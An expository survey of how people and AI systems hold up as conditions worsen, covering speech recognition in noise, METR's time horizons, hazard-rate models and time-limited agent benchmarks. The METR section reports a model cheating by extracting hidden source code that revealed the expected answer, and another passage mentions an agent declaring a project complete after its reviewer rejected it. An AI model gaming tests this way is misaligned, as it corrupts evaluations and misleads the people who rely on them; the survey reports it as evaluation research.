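A model can be about as accurate as people and still have a different slope (β). Across 73 matched conditions, CLIP's median accuracy was 2.5 percentage points above that of people, which was not a significant difference, but its β was 38% higher and its curvature (κ) was 91% higher. Two other transformers, ViT-L and SWAG, were about 10 points more accurate than people but did not differ significantly from them in slope or curvature.

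Vision transformers as a family matched people in curvature until Caglar and colleagues accounted for accuracy. More accurate systems tend to have lower curvature, and the transformers were mostly more accurate than people, so their curvature should have been lower than people's. Instead, it was significantly too high for their level of accuracy.

A median difference in accuracy near zero can also hide large gaps between models and people, particularly if many conditions are so easy or so hard that both score about the same. GoogLeNet's median difference from people was practically zero over 81 conditions, though it had fallen well behind them under noise and blur in 2018.

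Caglar and colleagues calculated a slope for the cost of reducing errors at each level of uniform noise. As noise increased, the slope rose gradually for people and more sharply for older convolutional networks. This fits the idea that the networks deteriorate more abruptly, but the slope does not measure accuracy.

The researchers suggest that users who want smooth degradation should choose the model with lower curvature when two models are equally accurate. Their results don't test this advice, because a test would have to show that κ predicts the shape of accuracy curves. Models can also resemble people on these measures but be less accurate. One group of networks trained on distorted pictures had more human-like slopes and curvature than ordinary networks but was 8 points less accurate than people. Networks trained on several types of noise were 18 points more accurate than people and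 had lower curvature than people did. Newer generations have replaced all of these models.

### Speech in noise

*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) compared 40 Arabic speakers with two commercial speech recognisers, Whisper and TurboScribe. The listeners were 20 sighted people with normal hearing, 10 blind people and 10 people with impaired hearing, who took off their hearing aids for the test. All the listeners could replay each of the 40 sentences as often as they liked before repeating it aloud. The background noise was passengers boarding an aircraft. The speech was much louder than the noise at +10 decibels (dB) and much quieter than it at −10 dB.

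The scores are 100% minus the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words. The last two columns compare the easiest level with the hardest.

| Listeners or system | +10 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB | Points lost | Logits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 98% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 13 | 2.16 |
| Sighted | 95% | 88% | 75% | 60% | 35 | 2.54 |
| Whisper | 94% | 85% | 70% | 55% | 39 | 2.55 |
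| TurboScribe | 92% | 82% | 65% | 50% | 42 | 2.44 |
| Hearing-impaired | 80% | 65% | 45% | 25% | 55 | 2.48 |

In percentage points, hearing-impaired listeners declined more than four times as much as blind listeners, and Aldholmi concludes that rates of decline varied substantially, but they hardly varied in logits. The somewhat smaller loss for blind listeners could be due to rounding, since a starting score of 98.5% instead of 98% would raise their loss to 2.45 logits. The conversion to logits is approximate because added words can push the error rate above 100%, but it suggests that the groups differ mainly in how much noise they can take before they begin to struggle, and much less in how fast they decline after that.

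The five ranked in the same order at every noise level. Aldholmi describes the machines' decline in heavy noise as sharp and similar to that of hearing-impaired listeners. But Whisper was never more than five points behind the sighted listeners, and the difference between the machines and the sighted listeners was not statistically significant. Arabic is also a hard test for these systems because they have learned from much less Arabic than English.

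The best speech recognisers transcribe noisy English more accurately than people do. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) had 20 people and seven speech recognisers transcribe the same recordings, with noise between −2.5 and 10 dB. The people could pause and replay the recordings. The table shows average word accuracy for the people and five of the recognisers.

| Listeners or system | Clean | Noisy | Points lost | Logits lost |
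|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 2.0 | 0.53 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 4.0 | 1.17 |
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 9.5 | 1.18 |
| Whisper Base (English) | 97.0% | 85.9% | 11.1 | 1.67 |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 25.9 | 2.35 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 36.4 | 2.53 |

QuartzNet is the clearest example of a system that does well on clean recordings but poorly in noise. It scored within half a point of people on clean recordings and 27 points below them in noise. The older system wav2vec2 started one point ahead of people and ended 15 behind. Its lead on clean recordings could be due to chance, but its deficit in noise is too large for that. Newer systems have replaced both. Parakeet and the large Whisper model beat people in both conditions, and Parakeet also lost much less than people did in logits. The large Whisper model lost about as many logits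 as people did, so its drop in percentage points was smaller because it started from a higher accuracy.

These figures include only a clean score and an average over several noise levels, so they can't be used to calculate how much accuracy falls per decibel or to rule out that the ranking reverses in heavier noise. Aldholmi reports that in one earlier English test, Whisper Large v3 outperformed native listeners in most kinds of noise but only matched them in real pub noise. In another, with second-language English, only one of four systems equalled or beat listeners, and only in mild noise.

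*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports a much larger human advantage. People understood 80% of key words when the noise was as loud as the speech, while a speech recogniser got more than 80% of words wrong in heavy noise. The human results came from nine volunteers and from earlier studies, so the paper is weak evidence against the larger matched test of 2026.

A high correlation between human and machine curves shows that they have a similar shape, but not that they fall at the same rate. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) played speech at increasing speeds to people and to a recogniser based on wav2vec2, and found a correlation of more than 0.99 between their changes in performance. Two falling straight lines would correlate perfectly even if one fell ten times as fast as the other. The machine's results also came from only 15 sentences at each speed.

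Software that makes speech sound cleaner can make it harder to understand. De Oliveira and colleagues tested five noise-removal programs. All five improved measured sound quality but lowered word accuracy for people and for the best speech recognisers. Even with the program that gave them the best results, people got 81.2% of words right, compared with 85.6% in the untreated noise. The recogniser QuartzNet improved with noise removal, from 58.2% to as much as 72.7%. Sound quality is therefore a poor measure of how bad conditions are when comparing people with machines, because the same processing can lower people's accuracy and raise a machine's.

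The averages also hide an unusual failure. Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating words that nobody said, and one transcript contained so many that its word accuracy was −2,061%. De Oliveira and colleagues counted all negative scores as zero to keep such cases from dominating the results. Otherwise, that transcript alone would have lowered an average over 30 recordings by another 69 percentage points. Counting it as zero better reflects the system's usual performance, but someone relying on live captions would still have to deal with the repetition.

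## Who holds up better as tasks get longer?

Task length is the most closely watched kind of severity for AI agents. On software tasks, people's success rates have usually fallen more slowly than AI models' as tasks get longer, so models led on short tasks and people on long ones. But the human data are weak, and by late 2025 the best model's decline was so close to people's that the data no longer showed at what task length the two success rates cross.

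### From success rates to time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed professionals on 170 tasks in software, machine learning and security, which took people between one second and 30 hours. The human attempts totaled 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

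Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers then fitted the curve

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets the steepness. In logits this is a straight line against the logarithm of task length, so every doubling of length costs the agent the same number of logits. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1. In practice, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both measure how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

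The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, when the model o3 reached 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

METR has since added much longer tasks, and published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on the update's tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom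 America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What moves a horizon

A horizon near the end of the tested range depends heavily on how analysts fit the curve. METR has shown this by recalculating the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways:

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon |
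|---|---|
| None | 12 h |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The first change improves the model's results but shortens its 50% horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, as with Wichmann and Hill's blinking observer, so it fell to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one. Without those failures, the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

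The second change removes only about 15% of the tasks. Most of its effect comes from a few long machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. The third change corrects for noise in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times therefore probably overstate how long those tasks are, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR is very unsure how large this correction should be and can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

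METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any modelling decision. Its published intervals account for this and often extend by a factor of two in each direction, but they can't account for cheating. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

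### A half-life for AI agents

Why should an agent that can do an eight-hour task fail at a 16-hour one, if the longer task is just one eight-hour stretch after another? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple answer. Suppose the agent runs the same risk of fatal error in every minute of human working time. This risk, the chance of failing in the next minute after getting this far, is its *hazard*. A constant hazard gives

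success rate = 0.5^(t / h)

and h is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 80% becomes 64% and 50% becomes 25%. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. A task would behave like this if it consisted of many steps and the agent had to get every one of them right.

Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. It didn't fit the human data. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would put them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes. He also pointed out that pooling results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

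Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

success rate = 0.5^((t / h)^κ)

where κ is the shape. A shape of 1 gives Ord's half-life model. Read as the course of a single task, a shape below 1 means that the hazard falls as the work goes on, and a shape above 1 means that it rises. Hamilton found shapes below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard on the strength of these results.

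To see what a lower shape does, take three performers with the same 50% horizon of four hours:

| Task length | Shape 1 | Shape 0.6 | Shape 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 64 hours | under 0.1% | 3% | 14% |

A lower shape value means a flatter curve, but it isn't better in itself. A machine with a shape of 0.6 outperforms a person with a shape of 0.37 on every task shorter than four hours and does worse on every longer one.

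The same formula gives 99% horizons of 3.5 minutes, 12 seconds and 0.15 seconds. The last figure is absurdly short for a skilled professional, which is a good reason to distrust these curves at the extremes. Hamilton found that the Weibull and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well, with each doing better for seven models. But according to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic one.

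### Falling risk, or a mixture of tasks?

Hamilton took the low shape parameter for humans to mean that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later. Zhao replied that no curve of success rate against task length can show this, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Within each task, the risk of failure per hour is constant. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 36% of eight-hour tasks and 34% of nine-hour tasks. If we treat these figures as the progress of a typical task, the risk appears to fall from 27% in the first hour to under 5% in the ninth. This happens because almost all the successes at eight hours come from the easy half.

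Zhao proves a general version of this. In a standard model of varying difficulty, tasks with any shape of κ or higher can together produce a Weibull curve of shape κ. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. The human figure of 0.37 may mean only that tasks of equal length varied more in difficulty for people, or that the people varied in skill. Tasks of similar length certainly vary in difficulty for machines. METR found that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

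Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant within tasks. If a task of length t has a constant hazard z, one run succeeds with probability e^(−zt), and two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2zt). Two runs of a one-hour task should therefore both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, even after averaging over tasks with different hazards. If both runs succeed more often than that, the hazard rises within tasks.

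Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the newer data set, nine of the ten models with horizons above 100 minutes showed signs of a rising hazard, but none did when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, which can't be checked with METR's data.

### The same steps inside a longer task

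Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 when another 24 steps followed. The model did worse in the longer version on 65 chains and better on 17.

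Three further experiments on new chains gave the same result. The loss was between 9.5 and 14 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, it was 31.5 points on the first 48 of 96 steps. In one experiment, among the Qwen3-8B runs that reached step 19, 1.8% failed in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% failed in those steps when the task continued to step 48.

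Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the decline. In the experiment that separated the causes, they lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens (word fragments). Asking for more answers lowered it by a further 1.3 points, which could be chance. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the loss. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a separate task, its failure rate fell back to its rate on a short task. Splitting long work into parts may therefore help, provided someone can check the result of each part before the next begins.

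A 16-hour task may therefore be harder than two eight-hour tasks in a row, even for an agent that never tires. But the evidence comes from only two open models and one artificial task. No people took part, so it can't show whether a longer task also makes people do worse on the early steps.

### Where the human and machine curves meet

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and defines an AI's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds at a fixed rate. People don't reach that rate on long tasks either. The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes instead defining the horizon as the task length up to which the AI succeeds more often than METR's human participants.

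With t in minutes, the fitted lines for GPT-5 and for people are

GPT-5: logit(success) = 4.10 − 0.58 × log₂ t

people: logit(success) = 2.55 − 0.39 × log₂ t

| Task length | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 93% |
| 15 minutes | 86% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 56% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 37% |
| 16 hours | 16% | 21% |

GPT-5 and the humans start almost exactly where the invented machine and person of the first section did, and the machine again declines faster. Their lines meet at log₂ t = (4.10 − 2.55) / (0.58 − 0.39). With unrounded slopes, the crossing is at 269 minutes, or about 4.5 hours, where both succeed on a little over a third of tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2.3 hours and the human one was about 1.6 hours. Comparing only the 50% horizons would therefore put GPT-5 ahead and would not show that people did better on the longest tasks.

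The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a crossover at 444 billion minutes, or roughly 845,000 years. Claude's slope was 0.40 logits per doubling and the human slope 0.38. Its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes implies a lead over people of about 0.7 logits on one-minute tasks. To find the crossover, the formula divides this lead by the difference in slopes and then raises 2 to the power of the result, so a tiny change in either slope has an enormous effect:

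| Difference in slopes, logits per doubling | Crossover |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 days |
| 0.03 | 32 years |
| 0.02 | about 130,000 years |
| 0.01 | longer than the age of the universe |
| 0 | none |

Rounding two slopes to two decimals can change their difference by 0.01, and the uncertainty from estimating the slopes is far larger. When METR compared ways of fitting its curves, giving every AI model the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks best. Estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information, and the crossover depends on those separate estimates.

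The human slope is just as doubtful. METR has played down its human success rates because participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks. On the two sets that contain the longer tasks, participants succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. The LessWrong post therefore includes a stronger baseline, in which people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. With that baseline, Claude's crossover drops from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's drops from 440 minutes to 39.4 minutes, which reverses the order of the two models and puts it slightly later than Claude's.

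This stronger baseline keeps people's success on one-minute tasks fixed and assumes a slower decline from there, so it also raises their predicted success on 36-minute tasks from about 63% to 77%. But better incentives might help mainly on tasks long enough to tempt people to give up, in which case the crossover would come later than 35.9 minutes.

When two curves are nearly parallel, the gap between them at tested task lengths is much more informative than the point where they cross. On 16-hour tasks, the fitted success rates are about 33% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for METR's participants. That is a modest lead over people who had little reason to persist, and it would shrink or reverse against a better human baseline. The crossover point adds no reliable information, and an interval that reflected its full uncertainty would probably have no upper limit.

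The crossover is also not a good measure of progress, because it grows rapidly whenever the two slopes converge, even if success rates at realistic lengths hardly change. According to the post, the crossover doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The post takes this as a sign that AI was approaching human level much faster than METR's trend suggests, but it also warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally and calls for better human data.

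### A much flatter curve from workers' ratings

METR's slopes may not apply to other work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They collected over 60,000 ratings from workers with experience in the relevant job. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

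A tenfold increase in task length lowered success by 0.27 logits, compared with 1.08 in the same regression on METR's data. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time, making tasks ten times as long would lower its success rate to 53% under the first estimate and 34% under the second.

Mertens and colleagues looked for reasons for the gap. METR's data include tasks that take seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones reduced the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Workers may misjudge how long a task takes, which would flatten the curve, but their estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Pooling the models could also flatten the curve, but the curves for individual models were mostly no steeper. The most likely remaining explanation is the tasks themselves. METR's tasks have checkable answers, and one undetected bug can ruin hours of work, whereas a report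 or lesson plan can still be acceptable with a weak paragraph.

The subject matter alone can't be the reason, because the slope for computing and mathematical jobs was 0.29, close to the average. The format of the test probably matters more. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. A task may take a person two days because they have to gather material, hold meetings and write many pages. A model that is given the material and writes one page does hardly more work than it would on a shorter task. If this is right, human time is a good measure of severity for METR's tasks but a poor one for these.

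Flat curves cause the same problem as parallel ones. The workers also judged whether each answer was at least as good as an average worker's, so 50% is a rough point of parity. The fitted curve crosses that level at about 2.6 hours, but it falls only from 58% for ten-minute tasks to 42% for 40-hour ones. Raising it by a tenth of a logit, or about 2.5 percentage points, would move the crossing to more than six hours. Mertens and colleagues found that the feasible task length doubled every 2.7 months, but when a curve is almost flat, a trivial improvement can produce a very short doubling time. For this reason, they prefer to measure progress by changes in success rates.

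### Effort instead of success

A performer can also hold up badly by needing ever more work for each success. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that AI systems search for proofs less efficiently than people, so that their effort should grow faster as problems get harder. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested this idea on 50 problems from a website where people solve mathematical puzzles with the help of programming. They measured human effort by the times of the five fastest solvers, and machine effort by the number of tokens a model generated per correct answer, including those spent on failed attempts. They then fitted

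machine effort = a × (human time)^b

An exponent b above 1 would support Gowers, but b was below 1 for 20 of 25 model configurations. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so the model used only about 56% more tokens on a problem that took people twice as long. However, the fit leaves out problems that a model solved less than half the time, where its search was most likely to have run out of control. Holmes and Schmitt also suspect that models gain much of their advantage from writing code quickly, which would hide a weakness in mathematical thinking.

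Success rates still fell as human time rose, in most cases close to Ord's half-life curve, and the best models had 50% horizons between about 2.5 and 4.3 hours. On these problems, reliability was a greater weakness for the models than the cost of each correct answer. The horizons also depend on which human solvers the models are compared with. GPT-5.4's horizon was 2.7 hours when measured against the single fastest solver of each problem and 107 hours against the 50 fastest. The difference is partly because slower solvers may have started days after a problem appeared, when the website's clock was already running. The website's rankings list only people who solved a problem, so they provide no human success rate and no crossover to compare with METR's.

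## What does a shortage of time do to people and to machines?

Time horizons measure a task's length by how long people need to complete it. Time pressure comes instead from how much time the performer is allowed, and it multiplies errors by up to 11 in the HEART tables. To plot time pressure on a degradation curve, an evaluator can count each halving of the time limit as one step of severity.

AI agents don't always use all the time they are allowed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents could check the clock, yet one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Because agents can stop early, comparing long runs with short ones is a poor way to measure how much extra time helps. *Into the Unknown* (2026) made this comparison for nine agents and 15 research problems and found no sign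 that an agent's longer runs produced better work. But an agent may run longer on the problems it finds harder, which would hide any benefit of the extra time. Only a study that sets the time limit itself can rule this out.

### Answering at the beep

People tend to make more mistakes when they hurry, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. In *SATBench*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022) measured this by asking 148 people to sort pictures into 16 categories and click their answer at a beep, which came between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the picture appeared. Accuracy rose gradually from near chance at the earliest beep to about 75% at best. The half second before the earliest beep included moving the mouse, so the low scores there don't mean that people need more than half a second to recognise a picture.

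Noise and blur lowered the accuracy people could reach but barely changed the steepness of their accuracy-time curve. Steepness here means the average curvature of a fitted curve, not logits lost per second.

An ordinary image network performs a fixed number of operations, so a later deadline doesn't improve its answer. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (Subramanian, Price and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested four types of network that can answer after fewer or more steps. A step might be a layer or a repeated cycle, and the paper showed that the number of steps closely tracks the amount of computation. One network barely improved after its first answer, while another improved gradually, much as people do. Across noise and blur, the steepness of the curve relating accuracy to time or steps was more constant for people than for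 any of the networks. The human and network curves have no meaningful crossover point, because nobody can say how many milliseconds of human time one step is worth. The networks are also old.

### Pictures that people need longer to see

Experimenters can also limit how long people see a picture but give them unlimited time to answer. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, used this method to define a picture's minimum viewing time, the shortest display after which most people can name the object. They showed 4,771 pictures for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupts further visual processing. Participants then chose the object's name from a list of 50. Seven people saw each picture at each duration, so the measure is reliable for large groups of pictures but rough for any single one.

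The models had no time limit. Most were much less accurate on pictures that people need longer to recognize, whereas people in the laboratory named even these almost perfectly when they had 10 seconds. CLIP models held up best. Nearly 90% of performance on the two benchmarks in the study came from pictures that people find easy, so a clean score is a poor measure of accuracy on the pictures that take people longer. However, Simon Kornblith of Anthropic, who was not involved in the study, said in Gordon (2024), *Image recognition accuracy*, that the best systems were "only a bit worse than humans" on those pictures.

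In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared models with people who had different amounts of time to look. The test had two answer options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
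| People, no limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

On objects in unusual poses, GPT-4o did better than people given 40 milliseconds but much worse than people with no time limit. Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as people with no time limit. The comparison favours people because the researchers chose almost half of the rotated pictures for having fooled another network, but the five networks still averaged only 80% on the other rotated pictures.

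When people had to hurry, their scores fell by 29 points on objects in unusual poses and by 8 points on upright objects. They scored practically the same on both without a time limit, so no rescaling could make these losses equal. Time pressure therefore does more harm on some hard pictures than on easy ones, even though the steepness of people's curves hardly changed with noise and blur.

Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, found a smaller effect with photographs of household objects. People scored 86% after 50 milliseconds and 92% after 200. A model called CoCa scored higher than people at 50 milliseconds, though the evidence for a real difference was weak. The two were level at 200 milliseconds.

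These results bear on the earlier image comparisons, because Geirhos and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds. The networks that scored higher were therefore compared with people who had only a glimpse.

### Equal minutes, unequal resources

AI agents can use extra time much as people do, by checking and revising their work, but the same amount of time doesn't give every agent the same resources. In the engineering tasks of *OWE-Bench*, which allow between 4 and 18 hours, Claude Fable 5.2 processed an average of 211 million tokens per attempt and GPT-6 Astra 89 million. *OWE-Bench* also tested shorter limits, at which typical runs of the two GPT models spent at least 93% of their time on calls to the model, compared with between 32% and 73% for the two Claude models. Token counts can't be used to compare agents with people, who spend their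 time reading, typing and thinking.

Limits on tokens or money would be fairer for some purposes, but they can change which performer does best, because converting minutes into tokens shifts each performer by a different amount. In *OWE-Bench*, Fable 5.2 overtakes Astra as the time limit grows, but Astra leads at every token count that its own runs reach. At equal cost, GPT-6.1 Sol does best between about $0.33 and $50 per attempt.

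The length of the time limit also affects what the test measures. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives data-science agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes, because producing a quick first solution and improving it step by step are different abilities.

### Agents under tighter limits

*OWE-Bench* tested six models at eight time limits, the shortest being 1/128 of the full time. For a task with the median full time of eight hours, the shortest limit is just under four minutes. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of what is attainable.

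| Model | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 |

Two systems with the same clean score can decline at different rates when time is short. Opus and Sol are practically tied at the full time limit, but with an eighth of the time Opus loses 65% of its score and Sol loses 35%, which leaves Sol with almost twice the score of Opus. Fable 5.2 and Astra swap ranks at around a quarter of the limit, so a buyer who needs results within an hour on an eight-hour task should probably ignore the ranking at the full limit.

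The GPT models keep working until time runs out under almost any limit. The Claude models stop on their own, Fable 5.2 after 82% to 88% of the allowed time and Opus after 60% to 75%, so a limit can lower a score without cutting a run short. When only its limit changed, from four hours to eight, Opus scored 14.3 points higher on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges, although about four-fifths of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. On the aircraft task, GLM-5.3 worked for the same time and scored the same whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen.

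To measure an agent at several time limits, it is safer to run it separately at each one than to save money by running it once at the longest limit and reading off its score along the way. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that a single run can mislead, because its agent's score after a given time varied significantly with the total time allowed. On two *OWE-Bench* tasks, however, a single run would have worked, since half-length runs ended with about the same score as full-length runs had at their halfway point.

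A short limit can also remove a whole stage of the work. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, asked agents to write training tasks that a particular model would solve sometimes but not always. To find out how hard a draft is, an agent has to run that model on it, adjust the draft and try again. At 45 minutes, most drafts were too easy or too hard. When the researchers gave the agent kimi-k3 180 minutes, its score out of 1 rose from 0.184 to 0.541:

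| Task suite | 45 minutes | 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office work) | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Terminal-Bench (software and terminal work) | 0.06 | 0.44 |

The agent did best on AutomationBench at the short time limit and on Terminal-Bench-Science at the long one. The longer runs also used a higher reasoning setting, so Luo and colleagues claim only that scores rose, not that time alone tripled them. Each usable task cost about the same at the short limit ($11.88) as at the long one ($12.62), because the agent spent over three times as much in the longer runs and produced about three times as many usable tasks.

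More time doesn't help on every task. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), an agent's average score rose from 9.8% to 15.0% when its limits went from two hours and 40 trial evaluations to four hours and 60. Two of the 16 tasks accounted for most of the gain. On another task, the agent used 60 evaluations instead of five and ended with a worse design.

### People and agents against the same clock

RE-Bench, published by Wijk and colleagues in 2024, is the best-known comparison of people and AI agents at matched time limits. It gave agents and human experts the same AI research engineering problems. The agents scored higher with two hours per problem, but the experts scored higher with 32 hours. If the longer limit counts as the favourable condition, people had the better clean score and agents did better under time pressure, which is the reverse of the invented example in the first section.

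The 32 hours in RE-Bench were a total across separate attempts. *OWE-Bench* found that Opus and Sol scored 5.7 points higher with one full-length run than with the better of two half-length runs. The RE-Bench result may therefore understate what people or AI could do with 32 uninterrupted hours.

This comparison is also out of date. People overtook the agents of 2024 because they gained more from extra time, but current agents keep improving for hours. In *OWE-Bench*, Fable 5.2 still gained 11 points from the last doubling of its time limit. The experts' lead at 32 hours may therefore have shrunk or disappeared. Neither *OWE-Bench* nor *AutoDataBench* tested people, so their results can't show how much time people now need to overtake agents, if they still do.

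*Buildrix* (2026) tested both AI agents and human engineers on eight building engineering tasks. The agents averaged 78 points and the engineers 84. The agents took only 9.3 minutes on average, but 21% of their runs failed, while the engineers succeeded every time. Because 9.3 minutes is the time the agents took and not a limit they were given, the result shows that agents can do fairly good work in about ten minutes, but not how much the engineers' scores would fall if they had only ten minutes too.

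At very short time limits, the evidence suggests that machines do better than people, both with pictures that people only glimpse and on engineering work that must be finished within minutes or a couple of hours. With ample time, people did better than most of the older vision models and the agents of 2024, but that is weak evidence about current systems. Settling this would take a study that gives experts and current agents the same problems at several limits, such as 15 minutes, two hours and two days. The evidence on people is especially limited, since HEART has no measured curve for time pressure.

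## What happens when inputs are unfamiliar or chosen to mislead?

Unfamiliarity has the largest multiplier in the HEART tables. For an AI system it means distribution shift, and an evaluator can treat the distance from familiar data as severity. The evaluator can then plot two curves against that distance. One shows average performance on inputs at a given distance, which matters when conditions in use happen to differ from the test. The other shows performance on the worst input within that distance, which matters when someone is deliberately looking for that input.

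A network can be much more accurate on randomly altered pictures than on pictures altered to mislead it. Suppose that for every picture in a test, one in a million of the possible slight alterations makes the network misread it. The network would be right 99.9999% of the time under random alterations, but wrong every time against an attacker who could find the harmful ones.

### Alphabets in the wrong order

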